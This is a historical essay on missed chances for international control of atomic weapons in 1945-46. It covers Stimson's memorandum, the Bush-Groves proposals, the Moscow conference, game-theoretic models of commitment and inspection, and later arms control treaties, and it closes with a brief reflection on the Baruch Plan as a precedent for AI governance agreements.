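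In the end, Truman barely told Stalin about the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of senior officials under Stimson had recommended that Truman inform the Soviets before using it, and perhaps suggest future talks to make it "an aid to peace". Oppenheimer and other scientists had pressed for this. But at the Potsdam conference in July, Stimson saw Stalin's government at first hand and found the Soviet police state oppressive. In a paper he gave Truman there, he doubted that any system of control could make it safe to share the discovery with Russia until the country became freer, and he advised going slowly.

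On 24 July Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusually destructive force. He did not suggest talks. Stalin said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan.

Truman could have followed the committee's advice in another minute of conversation, but it would probably have changed very little, because the bombing of Hiroshima was thirteen days away. When Stalin gave Kurchatov his orders that August, he explained that the bomb had shaken the world and destroyed the "equilibrium", and he would have had the same reason for alarm if Truman had told him about it more courteously.

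### Stimson's memorandum

Within weeks of Potsdam, Stimson had changed his mind. On 11 September, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945), he admitted that he still found it difficult to share the bomb with a police state, but said he no longer believed the United States could use it to make the Soviet Union freer. He thought demanding this would only cause resentment.

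Stimson proposed that the United States approach Moscow directly, after consulting the British. It might offer to stop making and improving bombs if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three governments promised not to use one without the consent of all three. The three could also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. France and China would join later, and the UN after them. Stimson considered the direct approach the most important point, because he thought Moscow would not take a proposal seriously if it came from a large group of countries.

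The rule on use would have given Stalin a veto over the American bomb, which Baruch never offered him. The veto would have been only as reliable as an American promise, but it might have served one of Stalin's main aims in the autumn of 1945, which was to reduce the diplomatic value of the American monopoly.

Stimson's proposal did not include inspection, so neither side would have had an agreed way to find out if the other was cheating. He wanted to build trust with the Soviets first, and conceded that the Americans might be "gambling on their good faith" and could bring the first Soviet bomb a little closer. His terms would also have let the United States keep its impounded bombs on its own soil, along with its factories and experts, while the Soviet Union would have stopped its work without having a bomb.

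Truman and Stimson read the memorandum together on 12 September, and Truman agreed that "we must take Russia into our confidence". He asked Stimson to present it to the cabinet on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office.

Stimson told the cabinet that the United States should share basic science with the Soviets, not the design of the bomb. Acheson, standing in for Byrnes, who was at a foreign ministers' meeting in London, supported him. But the discussion turned into an argument about whether to "give" the Russians the bomb, which nobody had proposed. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, called the secret "the property of the American people". The next day's newspapers attributed to Wallace a plan to give the secret away, and Senator Connally called for complete secrecy. Acheson later said that the discussion had been "unworthy of the subject".

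Much of the information in dispute was already in print. On 12 August 1945 the US government had published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the Manhattan Project had made the bomb. Groves had supported its release because he wanted to set the limit on what people could say in public. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies, and it helped the Soviet programme more than Groves had expected.

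Truman asked everyone to write down their views. Acheson recommended talks with Moscow soon, leading to a mutual renunciation of further work on weapons "with adequate inspection", as an archive's summary puts it. Stimson had left out inspection. Acheson also warned that Moscow would see the joint work of the United States, Britain and Canada as a combination against it. Patterson backed Stimson completely in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. He argued that the monopoly could not last more than twenty years even on the most hopeful estimate, so policy should aim at what came after it.

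In late September 1945, Stimson's successor at the War Department and the acting Secretary of State both supported his idea, and Truman had spoken well of it. Truman's message to Congress of 3 October called for talks with Britain and Canada and then with other countries. Acheson, whose assistant had drafted the opening of the message, thought this left Stimson's idea possible. A few days later, Truman told reporters at Reelfoot Lake in Tennessee that if the Soviets caught up, they would have to do it "on their own hook, just as we did". He was talking about engineering know-how, which Stimson had not offered to share either.

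The idea then lapsed. Stimson, its chief advocate, had retired, and Byrnes, who now took charge, had told him before leaving for London that he opposed any attempt to cooperate with Stalin.

### Chace's lost chance

In his 1996 *Foreign Affairs* article, Chace argues that if Truman had followed Stimson and Acheson, the two powers "might well have reached an agreement" to check the spread of nuclear weapons. His case depends largely on American policy being unsettled. He quotes McGeorge Bundy, who helped Stimson write his memoirs, describing Truman as "not an initiator but a chooser". Such a president might have sided with Stimson if Stimson had stayed in office, or if Acheson had been Secretary of State. Britain was not an obstacle at first, since Attlee, the prime minister, had concluded in August that he, Truman and Stalin should confer. The spy scandal, the crisis over Iran and Kennan's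 telegram were still months away.

Chace's account of Soviet motives is plausible too. Stalin told Kurchatov in August 1945 that the bomb would "remove a great danger from us". If that danger was the American monopoly, an offer to end it addressed the reason for the Soviet programme. Making the offer privately, as to an equal, also avoided the humiliation of losing votes at the UN. Chace's argument requires only that Stalin preferred a world in which neither side had the advantage, not that he was trusting or well-meaning.

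Chace also suggests that Roosevelt might have explored a different bargain, which would have let only the great powers have bombs and fixed how many each could make. This fits what is known about Stalin much better, because he would not have had to give up his own bomb. But someone in Washington would have had to tell Congress that the government was consenting to Soviet atomic weapons. Chace calls it "a very hard sell", and nobody proposed it in 1945.

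Chace's claim about Roosevelt is weaker. He follows Bundy in thinking that Roosevelt would have taken a workable agreement seriously, but does not mention that Roosevelt considered and rejected the idea at Hyde Park. Roosevelt didn't show the Hyde Park agreement to any of his advisers. In a memorandum of 25 September 1944, reproduced by the Atomic Archive, Bush told Conant that the president "had thought the matter only part way through". Roosevelt might therefore have changed his mind by the autumn of 1945, as Stimson did, but the written evidence is against Chace's claim.

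The larger problem is that Stalin would probably have responded to Stimson's offer by agreeing to talk and asking for more. He had ordered the crash programme to build the bomb three weeks before Stimson finished his memorandum, but his hard line over Romania and Bulgaria that September is a better guide to how he would have bargained. He would have taken an American offer in those weeks as proof that toughness was working.

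Stalin might even have signed Stimson's version, a ban without inspectors, because he could have continued work on a bomb in secret, while the American press and Congress would have noticed if their own government broke the ban. It was therefore the version he was most likely to accept, but it was also the least likely to stop him. Acheson's version required adequate inspection, so Soviet secrecy would have been an obstacle to it, as it was to Baruch's.

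Chace could answer that inspection might have become acceptable after a year or two of an agreement that both sides seemed to be keeping. This was Stimson's own theory, and nobody can rule it out. But it depends on the Soviet programme having slowed down during that time, and no Soviet document suggests that Stalin considered slowing it on any terms.

### Bush's stages and the Moscow conference

In late October, about three weeks before Attlee was due in Washington, Byrnes told his colleagues that Truman had expressed no views on what the talks should cover, according to the State Department's minutes. Byrnes asked Bush for a plan.

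Bush's memorandum of 5 November was the first American proposal to arrange control in stages. In the first stage, a UN agency would spread scientific information, and scientists would have free access to one another's basic research. In the second, the UN would set up an inspection system while countries gradually exchanged information about their raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret know-how. In the last, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses.

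A few days later Bush added a suggestion that deserves more attention than it gets, not least because Groves signed it. Bush and Groves proposed in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development* that the United States keep producing fissile material but announce that it would not assemble it into bombs. It would store the material in bars for future power stations and invite international inspectors to check them once an inspection system was working. They wanted to show that the country did not intend to launch a surprise attack.

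The United States would have given up very little by making the gesture. The bars would not have protected Moscow for long, since plutonium metal can be made into weapon parts within days. But the United States could have taken this limited step before Soviet inspection, and the plans of 1946 more or less lacked such a step. Bush and Groves proposed it only tentatively, and Baruch's plan did not include it. It would have answered part of the Soviet complaint that the Americans meant to keep making bombs throughout the talks.

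On 15 November 1945, Truman read reporters the declaration in which he, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, referred the problem of controlling atomic energy to the UN (Truman Library, 1945). In *Evatt to Chifley*, Evatt (1945) told Australia's prime minister that the three had in substance decided "to pass the buck". Nobody at the Washington meeting had suggested talking to Moscow first, though Stimson had warned that not doing so was the worst approach.

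Byrnes then got a second chance at a direct approach, more or less by accident, when he arranged to meet the Soviet and British foreign ministers in Moscow. By then he had seen that the bomb was not winning him concessions, and he had come to support a version of Bush's plan. Two of his officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, had revised it so that work on one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. This could have helped Moscow by letting American concessions start earlier, but it worried others. On 17 December the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, asked Byrnes to add the Washington declaration's commitment to stages to the proposal, and Vandenberg soon insisted on stages as well.

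The United Kingdom Delegation's *Record of Conversation* shows that Bevin also asked at that meeting for the new commission to report to the Security Council instead of the General Assembly. Byrnes pointed out that this would let the Russians use the veto. Five days later Molotov asked for the same thing. Historians usually treat this as the Soviet condition for accepting the commission, but it is poor evidence that Moscow was planning to wreck the talks, because Bevin, an American ally, had proposed it first and for his own reasons.

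But Molotov wanted more than reports. His amendments, in the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes, Sixth Formal Session, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945), would have made the commission work under the Council's direction and submit its rules of procedure for approval. The Russians argued at length on 23 December, although Conant, who was there as Byrnes's adviser, wrote to Bush that they "didn't argue or talk back". The State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting, Conference of Foreign Ministers* (1945) records Molotov repeating that atomic energy was mainly a matter of security and that the Council must therefore guide the commission's work. Bevin, who had by then noticed that many people in England wanted the commission to answer only to the Assembly, suggested letting the Council send it instructions on matters affecting security,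 and the final agreement took that approach.

Conant was right in a narrower sense, because Molotov argued only about which body would be in charge, not about atomic control itself. Chace observes that nobody asked specific questions about the three governments' own atomic policies. Soviet consent to the commission was a success for Byrnes, but it was not evidence that Stalin would accept inspectors.

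Byrnes could have raised Bush's second stage when he went to Moscow to see Stalin. He had a leading atomic scientist in his party, and neither government had yet publicly committed itself to a detailed plan. The Soviets would probably have said they would consider inspection after a ban on the bomb, as Gromyko did six months later. But Washington would have learned this before writing its own plan, and might have thought harder about what it could do first.

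Bush's plan would have done no better than Baruch's if the Americans had pressed it in full. It required the Soviets to open their laboratories and plants to foreigners before the Americans gave up any bombs. Stalin was unlikely to permit even the first stage, in which scientists would visit one another freely.

### Stalin's death and other large changes

Zubok speculates that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945. This scenario depends on a single plausible event, since Stalin was sixty-six and had worn himself out during the war. But Zubok was writing about Soviet policy towards the United States in general. Zaidi and Dafoe cite him for one way the Soviet Union might have come to accept a junior position in the world, which they think could have made control possible.

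If Stalin had died in 1945, his likely successors would have included Molotov, who was already running Soviet diplomacy, and Beria, who was running the bomb programme. They would have inherited a project that had priority for the country's resources, soon after a demonstration of what it could produce. When Stalin died in 1953, his successors relaxed several of his policies within months, but they tested a hydrogen device that August and did not make their first big offer on international control until 1955. By then they had a deterrent. Without one in 1945, new and insecure leaders might have found it even harder than Stalin to tell their generals that they had given up the bomb.

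Stalin's death could have changed more than any American decision, because so much of Soviet policy depended on him. A successor might have quarrelled less, accepted some foreign inspectors and slowed the atomic programme, but Beria might have taken power and done none of these things.

The other conditions on Zaidi and Dafoe's list would have required much larger changes. One is that the two powers had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia, either because the Soviet Union was less expansionist or because the United States minded less. Bevin's talk with Byrnes in December 1945 gives an idea of how much that would involve. Before they reached atomic energy, they had discussed disputes over Greece, Turkey, Iran, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, and settling one would have left the rest. Bevin thought the world was drifting into "three Monroes", meaning three powers each claiming a sphere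 of influence, as the United States had done in the Americas with the Monroe Doctrine.

Another condition that would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find is rough equality in both conventional and atomic forces. In 1945 the Soviet Union was ahead in conventional forces and the United States in atomic ones, so both balances would have had to change. Atomic equality would have required the Soviet bomb to come years earlier or the American one years later. Two powers with similar arsenals might have agreed to cap them, but equality would not have made Soviet territory easier to inspect.

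Zaidi and Dafoe also imagine leaders who looked much further ahead or feared an arms race far more. Such leaders are easier to imagine on the American side. Stimson wrote that he wanted a bargain with some chance of saving civilisation "not for five or for twenty years, but forever", and Patterson and Acheson made much the same argument. No Soviet official of their rank is known to have written to Stalin in similar terms.

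### Ranking the changes

The table lists the changes from smallest to largest. Stalin's death is the hardest to rank because it would have been a single event but would have made most of the surviving evidence about Soviet policy useless.

| Change | What it required | What it could plausibly have altered |
|---|---|---|
| Truman says more at Potsdam, July 1945 | A longer conversation, which his advisers had recommended | Almost nothing |
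| Byrnes asks about inspection in Moscow, December 1945 | A question to Stalin or Molotov | Better-informed American terms in 1946 |
| Washington adopts the Bush-Groves storage idea, November 1945 | A presidential announcement, at little military cost | A weaker Soviet complaint about continued bomb-making |
| Truman adopts Stimson's approach, autumn 1945 | A decision against the advice of Byrnes, and support in Congress | Direct talks, perhaps a signed promise without inspection |
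| Roosevelt and Churchill accept Bohr's advice, 1944 | Two leaders reverse themselves | Talks before anyone had a bomb, or an earlier Soviet programme |
| Stalin dies, autumn 1945 | One death | Possibly a great deal, in an unknown direction |
| Few disputes, equal forces or far-sighted leaders on both sides | Many changes over several years | A lasting agreement |

Of the choices open to Washington, Stimson's proposal offered the most relative to the change it required. Truman already had the proposal, and serious people supported it. The main risk Stimson identified was that the Soviets would get the bomb a little sooner. That risk was small, because they were already working as fast as they could and Stimson was not offering them the design. As a rough guess, a direct approach might have had a 25% chance of producing some kind of signed declaration, and no more than a few percent chance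 of producing one that stopped the Soviet programme.

Bohr's proposal came at a better moment but needed a much bigger change, and the Soviets might have built their first bomb sooner as a result. The storage idea could not have produced an agreement on its own, but it would have combined well with Stimson's approach. Stimson offered to impound the bombs, and Bush and Groves had worked out a way for outsiders to check that the Americans had done something similar. Neither the storage idea nor Stimson's approach would have got foreigners into a Soviet plant.

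## Could any agreement have been safe for both sides?

Letting foreigners into Soviet plants would have made an agreement safer for the United States but more dangerous for the Soviet Union. If any terms that reassured one government would have alarmed the other, better diplomacy could not have helped. Later research by political scientists on this kind of bargain suggests that a complete ban on atomic weapons could not have been safe for both sides with the monitoring of the 1940s, though a more modest agreement might have been safe enough.

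### Promises that would later be worth breaking

A commitment problem arises when both sides would gain from a bargain but at least one cannot trust the other to keep it later. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how this can cause a war even between governments that understand each other's motives perfectly. Because war is costly, there is always some peaceful settlement that both would prefer to fighting. But if one government is about to grow stronger, it will have good reason to demand more once it has, and nobody can hold it to a promise not to. The other may therefore decide to fight while its chances are still good. Fearon points out that it may do so even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept.

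In his model, the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ is the rising state's chance of winning a war now, p₂ is its chance later, c is what a war would cost the declining state, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much governments care about the future. Attack is more likely to pay if the coming shift in power is large and the war is cheap. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) likewise traces several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power.

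In 1946 the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was going to get it. International control would have required the United States to promise to scrap its bombs once it had seen the Soviet mines and plants, and the Soviet Union to promise not to build any once the American bombs were gone. Each country would have had to keep its promise when it had the most to gain by breaking it.

One way out that Fearon mentions is for the rising state to give away some of the sources of its new strength. The Atomic Development Authority would have taken over uranium mines and reactors for much the same purpose. But a government that gives up a source of strength may face new demands that it can no longer resist. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently wanted in order to defend Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. Stalin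 could have had the same fear about handing over his uranium mines.

Another possible solution is to make weapons programmes visible. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, summarises an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that if rivals could see a programme from the start, they would threaten to stop it, so no government would waste money beginning one. Inspection ought therefore to solve the problem.

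### Inspection that reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that governments seldom let inspectors in because an inspector who can find hidden weapons can usually also find other things, such as targets. They call this the transparency-security trade-off.

In the model, one state might arm and another watches it. In each period the first state can spend k trying to arm, and it succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watcher notices the attempt with probability τ, which is higher if the first state has admitted inspectors. Under a deal, the watcher offers better political terms and the first state does not arm. If the watcher catches the first state cheating, the deal ends.

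To deter cheating, the deal must satisfy

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, and G is how much more a state gains by cheating successfully than by being caught. The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is the profit it can expect from cheating. This transparency requirement sets a minimum for τ. The security requirement sets a maximum, because the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would do better to attack or to race ahead. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum.

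Surprisingly, in the model a deal is always possible if inspection reveals cheating and nothing else, however tempting it is to cheat. The country watching for violations would see one at once and could respond as well as if it had never made a deal. But this holds only if that country keeps its own weapons. The model is too optimistic about 1946 because the United States would have had to scrap its bombs, which would have left it less able to respond to a violation.

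The Baruch Plan's ban on atomic bombs needed stricter monitoring than a cap would have, because a few hidden bombs matter most when nobody else has any. That monitoring was also especially risky for the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to reveal most in countries like it, where the government hides much of ordinary life and runs the relevant plants itself. Beria was in charge of both the secret police and the bomb project, so inspectors at the atomic plants would also have been inspecting the men who protected the regime.

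The Americans also had something to hide, because foreign inspectors in 1946 would have discovered how small the American stockpile was. In the disarmament talks of the early 1930s, Britain had resisted inspection partly because it would have shown how run-down its own stocks were.

The appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* quotes a 1951 CIA estimate that freer inspection would make it harder for Moscow to hide weapons but would put more American secrets at risk. A 1959 Soviet proposal described the same trade-off from the Soviet side. Both documents were written after the UN talks. The closest Soviet equivalent from the time of the talks is the secret 1948 directive, which warned that a control body would become a Western tool but did not discuss targets or spies. The trade-off fits Stalin's behaviour well, though no known document shows him weighing it.

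The evidence is better for Iraq. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but he kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, relying on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that he did so because he feared for his life. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly placed people in the inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. American officials took his obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Soviet refusals are therefore weak evidence of what Moscow was hiding, although it was hiding a bomb programme in 1946.

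A neutral inspectorate could in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only violations. The Authority was supposed to be such a body. But Skobeltsyn, the physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international organisation to be "in reality, probably… American", according to Zaidi and Dafoe. The later history of the Iraq inspections suggests his worry was reasonable.

### An example with invented numbers

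The two governments' needs conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that each values fully established international control at 80 and an arms race at 60. Moscow's worst outcome, worth 10, is that Washington abandons the deal after inspectors have mapped the Soviet mines and plants. Washington's worst outcome, worth 0, is undetected Soviet cheating.

If Moscow thinks the chance of completion is p, signing is worth 80p + 10(1 − p), which is more than 60 only if p is above 50/70, about 71 per cent. Signing is worth 80q to Washington, where q is the chance that control holds, so Washington needs q to be above 75 per cent. Both governments prefer control to a race, but both would refuse a deal they thought had a 70 per cent chance of working.

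If the Americans disarmed first, as Gromyko proposed, a collapse would hurt Moscow less because the American bombs would be gone. The value of a collapse to Moscow might rise from 10 to 50, and Moscow would then sign if p were above 10/30, or about 33 per cent. But Washington would have given up its bombs before knowing whether inspectors would ever get in. If this lowered the value of being cheated from 0 to −20, Washington would need 80 per cent confidence and would have less reason to be confident.

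| Illustrative case | Moscow signs above | Washington signs above |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet sites open first, American bombs go last | 71% | 75% |
| American bombs go first | 33% | 80% |
| Soviet sites open first, but both value a race at only 30 | 29% | 38% |

The last row shows why Zaidi and Dafoe think leaders who feared an arms race far more might have reached an agreement.

Looser inspection would not have solved the problem. Suppose strict inspection gives Washington 85 per cent confidence and leaves the value of Moscow's bad outcome at 10, while light inspection gives Washington 60 per cent confidence and raises that value to 40. Moscow then needs 71 per cent confidence to accept strict inspection and 50 per cent to accept light inspection. If Moscow has 60 per cent confidence, it will accept only light inspection, while Washington will accept only strict inspection.

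The example assumes that Stalin preferred a world without atomic bombs to an arms race. If he valued having his own bomb at 85, he would have refused a deal worth 80 even if he had been certain it would hold. Williams thinks Stalin would not have accepted even a temporary American advantage. The example shows that two governments that wanted control could still have failed to get it, but not whether Stalin wanted it.

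### Small steps, simultaneous steps and smaller bargains

The governments did not have to risk everything on a single decision. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that governments can build trust through costly signals, concessions that a trustworthy government would risk and an untrustworthy one would not. In his model, reassurance works if trustworthy governments are more willing than others to take risks for cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested the model in laboratory experiments, describe the hope as finding signals costly enough to be believed but not too costly to try.

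Suppose Washington thought there was a 20 per cent chance that Stalin would keep a deal, and asked him to let foreign geologists into one uranium mine. If he was 80 per cent likely to agree if he meant to keep the deal, and 20 per cent likely if he didn't, his consent would have raised Washington's estimate to 50 per cent. Passing a second, equally revealing test would have raised it to 80 per cent, enough for Washington to sign in the example above. The second increase is optimistic, because if Stalin had faked cooperation once, he would probably have done it again.

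American signals had a similar weakness. Bush and Groves's idea of storing fissile material as bars would have required so little sacrifice that even a government planning to keep its bombs could have done it. Shutting a Hanford reactor in front of Soviet visitors would have been a stronger signal, because it would have slowed American production.

Kydd's condition also limits what such steps could have achieved, because they reassure governments that are willing to cooperate but cannot make an unwilling one do so. If Stalin was set on the bomb, Washington would have learned this from small steps while giving up little, but they would not have produced international control. Stalin could also have used the time to finish the bomb.

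The risk would have been shared more evenly if the United States had dismantled some bombs each time the Soviet Union opened a site. Moscow came close to this in 1948, when it accepted that treaties on the ban and on control could take effect together. But even if both treaties had taken effect on the same day, inspection and disarmament would not have been equally quick or reversible. The United States could have rebuilt a bomb from the same material, but the Soviet Union could not have made a mine secret again after inspectors had seen it.

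Fearon's discussion of territory suggests that such exchanges work if the two sides can trade in pieces small enough that neither ever gains a decisive advantage, because the commitment problem then disappears. In 1946 there were few pieces to trade. The Americans had nine bombs, and the Soviet programme depended on a handful of mines and plants, so even one exchange would have mattered a great deal.

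A less ambitious bargain could have avoided some of this. If each side had been limited to, say, fifty bombs, looser inspection might have been enough, and Stalin would have kept his programme. Congress would have disliked this as much as the great-power bargain that Chace imagines Roosevelt exploring, though the United States would have given up only about three years of monopoly.

A test ban would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil if aircraft could detect explosions from outside the country, as they did in 1949. The Americans had no such detection system in 1946, and Zaidi and Dafoe report that many officials opposed building one because they were so sure of the American lead. Moscow would have had little reason to accept a ban anyway, since the Americans had already tested their bomb before the Soviets had one to test.

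### Forcing Moscow to accept

The United States could also have tried to make refusal more dangerous than acceptance. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, famous as a pacifist in the First World War, advocated this. In a letter of 5 May to Walter Marseille, Russell (1948) wrote that as soon as Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan, he had urged the countries that favoured control to form an alliance and threaten Russia with war unless it joined them and let inspectors in.

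Russell later denied having advocated preventive war, and scholars still argue about what he meant. Perkins (1994) distinguishes a call to attack from a call to attack if Moscow refuses certain terms. David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* (2002), attributes the conditional position to Russell and says he made the threat to prevent a war. This reading fits most of his public statements. But the distinction matters less when the person making the threat expects it to fail. Russell told Marseille that he did not think the Russians would "yield without war", and that a war would be worthwhile even if they overran western Europe. In an October 1945 article, he had written that a pretext "would not be difficult to find".

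Albert Einstein, who shared Russell's wish for a world government, wanted to invite the Soviet Union to join one and, if it refused, to set up the organisation without it but let it join later. This would have been much safer, but it would not have stopped the Soviet bomb.

Some Americans went as far as Russell or further. Zaidi and Dafoe list the air force generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favoured using force while the monopoly lasted. In 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

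In the illustrative example, a believable threat that cut the value of refusing from 60 to 30 would have worked, because Moscow would then have needed only 29 per cent confidence to sign. But the same threat would have made inspection more frightening, since the inspectors would have been mapping targets for a government that had just threatened to bomb those targets. It would also have given Stalin more reason to want his own bomb.

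The threat was not very believable either. The United States still had few bombs, and its planners did not know where to drop them. The secrecy that kept inspectors out of the Soviet Union also protected its plants from attack. Strategists told Russell that neither air power nor atomic bombs could stop the Red Army from reaching the English Channel. They advised waiting a few years and said Russia would still have no bomb in that time. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than sixteen months after Russell's letter.

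American politics also counted against a war. Voters were tired of fighting and wanted the troops home. Many officials thought a surprise attack was contrary to American principles and believed they could contain the Soviet Union through alliances and economic aid. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a limited strike would probably have led to a general war, with millions of Soviet deaths and a Soviet occupation of much of Europe for at least a year. They call these estimates crude, but the war would have been attractive only if the true figure were far lower.

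Public support for a preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb. Fearon's condition helps explain the timing. It holds that a government attacks when it expects to lose a lot of power and expects the war to do it little harm. A war with the Soviet Union looked likely to do serious harm, and Groves's forecast made the loss of power seem distant.

Even a successful threat might not have produced lasting control. Iraq accepted inspectors after its defeat in 1991 and stopped its programmes, but it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. The Soviet Union was far larger than Iraq, and the alliance would have had to maintain its threat for decades.

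### What later agreements asked for

The superpowers later signed several agreements on nuclear weapons, but none required nearly as much of them as the American plans of 1946 would have. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let them keep their bombs and promise only to negotiate about disarmament. Most of its inspections take place in countries that agreed not to have nuclear weapons.

| Agreement | What the superpowers gave up | How the other side checked |
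|---|---|---|
| American plans, 1946 (never signed) | All atomic bombs, and national control of dangerous plants | Resident foreign staff and inspectors |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No weapons | Inspection mainly of other countries |
| Missile limits (SALT I and the ABM Treaty), 1972 | Additional missile launchers and most missile defences | Satellites and other outside means |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | No inspections |
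| INF Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles of intermediate range | Satellites and inspectors |

By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. A few dozen hidden missiles would not have changed that, so each could tolerate some uncertainty about the other's arsenal.

Satellites made it possible to count missile silos without entering the country. Coe and Vaynman argue that this explains why the 1972 limits were agreed when a similar American proposal of 1964, which required inspectors, failed. Their argument is only partly convincing, because American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, although the pictures and coverage improved. The 1964 proposal would also have kept the Soviet Union behind the United States, as they acknowledge in a footnote, whereas by 1972 it had nearly caught up. Better monitoring and rough equality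 arrived together, so the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

Governments can sign an arms control agreement without sharing a single purpose. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration used the 1972 treaty on missile defences to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage at the same time.

The INF Treaty talks are more instructive about inspection. In the early 1980s the United States demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. It withdrew the demand as an agreement came closer, because American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in the United States. The CIA even advised doing without inspectors. The two sides settled for limited inspections, including a sensor at the gate of one Soviet factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted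 one. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse. No evidence shows that Baruch did this, but Stalin's refusal meant that Congress never had to decide whether to let Soviet citizens into Oak Ridge.

The Soviets changed their minds in large part because of politics. Gorbachev's colleagues concluded that the generals opposed inspectors partly to hide disorder in the armed forces. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), leadership changes and other domestic upheavals can make arms control possible. That somewhat supports Zubok's idea that a successor to Stalin might have been more accommodating, although Gorbachev came to power more than thirty years after Stalin's death.

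### How long would a treaty have lasted?

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a ban without inspectors could fail. President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme and kept it going for almost twenty years. The United States had disarmed first, but gained neither trust nor compliance by doing so. This weakens the case for the Gromyko proposal and for Stimson's approach, since both relied on a ban before inspection.

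The Soviet violation of the Biological Weapons Convention is weaker evidence against the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. A biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory, while a plutonium programme needs reactors and large amounts of uranium, which are harder to disguise, and the Authority would have had staff in the country. The Soviet leaders who cheated in the 1970s were also a different government from Stalin's, but they had thousands of nuclear warheads and much less need of a secret weapon than he had in 1946.

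According to a study that Coe and Vaynman quote, the United States opposed routine inspections under the convention even after the scale of the Soviet violation came to light, mainly to protect defensive research in its own laboratories.

Detecting a violation would not have been enough unless other governments acted on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the agreement. Baruch's adviser Hancock had the same worry in 1946. A false alarm would also have been dangerous, because a government that wrongly suspected cheating might have seized the nearest reactor.

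Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement might quickly have broken down, because monitoring was difficult and a change in international relations, domestic politics or public opinion could have led either country to leave. If the stages had taken five years, Groves's minimum, with the same risk of collapse each year, that risk would have had to be below about 6.5 per cent a year to give the 71 per cent chance of completion that Moscow needs in the example. At 15 per cent a year, the chance would have been only 44 per cent.

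The late 1940s were a risky period. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviet blockade of Berlin began that June. Neither crisis was about atomic weapons, so an atomic energy treaty would probably not have prevented either one. If a treaty had been signed at the start of 1947, the Authority might have finished surveying Soviet uranium by the time the blockade began, about eighteen months later. In that case, a collapse of the treaty during the blockade would have come at the worst time for Moscow.

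Later treaties lasted longer, but few of them were permanent. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists the INF Treaty among several abandoned agreements, and notes that Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency measures in 2023. When the INF Treaty ended in 2019, after some thirty years, the United States and Russia still had thousands of warheads and neither could safely attack the other. If a complete ban had begun in 1947 and collapsed after thirty years, no country would have had a bomb, and the first to build one could have threatened all the rest.

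## What does the case show about missed chances for AI agreements?

In recent years, people who want governments to limit artificial intelligence (AI) have taken an interest in the Baruch Plan. Many of them worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, because they doubt that its makers could control it. Some think the United States and China could agree on limits now, while others think the two countries have already missed a chance. Each group can support its view by citing selected parts of the 1946 record.

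### How people use the precedent

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign group, treats the plan as a model to improve on. Some academics have instead returned to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the American document on which the plan was based. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a 2024 paper in which Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the report's idea of international control. They admitted that governments would have to give up a good deal of sovereignty and that the idea has no modern precedent, but thought new technologies might make something on that scale necessary.

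These writers are right that the world's strongest country once offered, formally and in public, to put its most powerful technology under an international body. But to improve on that offer, they would have to do more than drop Baruch's penalties. That change would have left the disputes over foreign access and over who moved first, and either could have stopped the plan.

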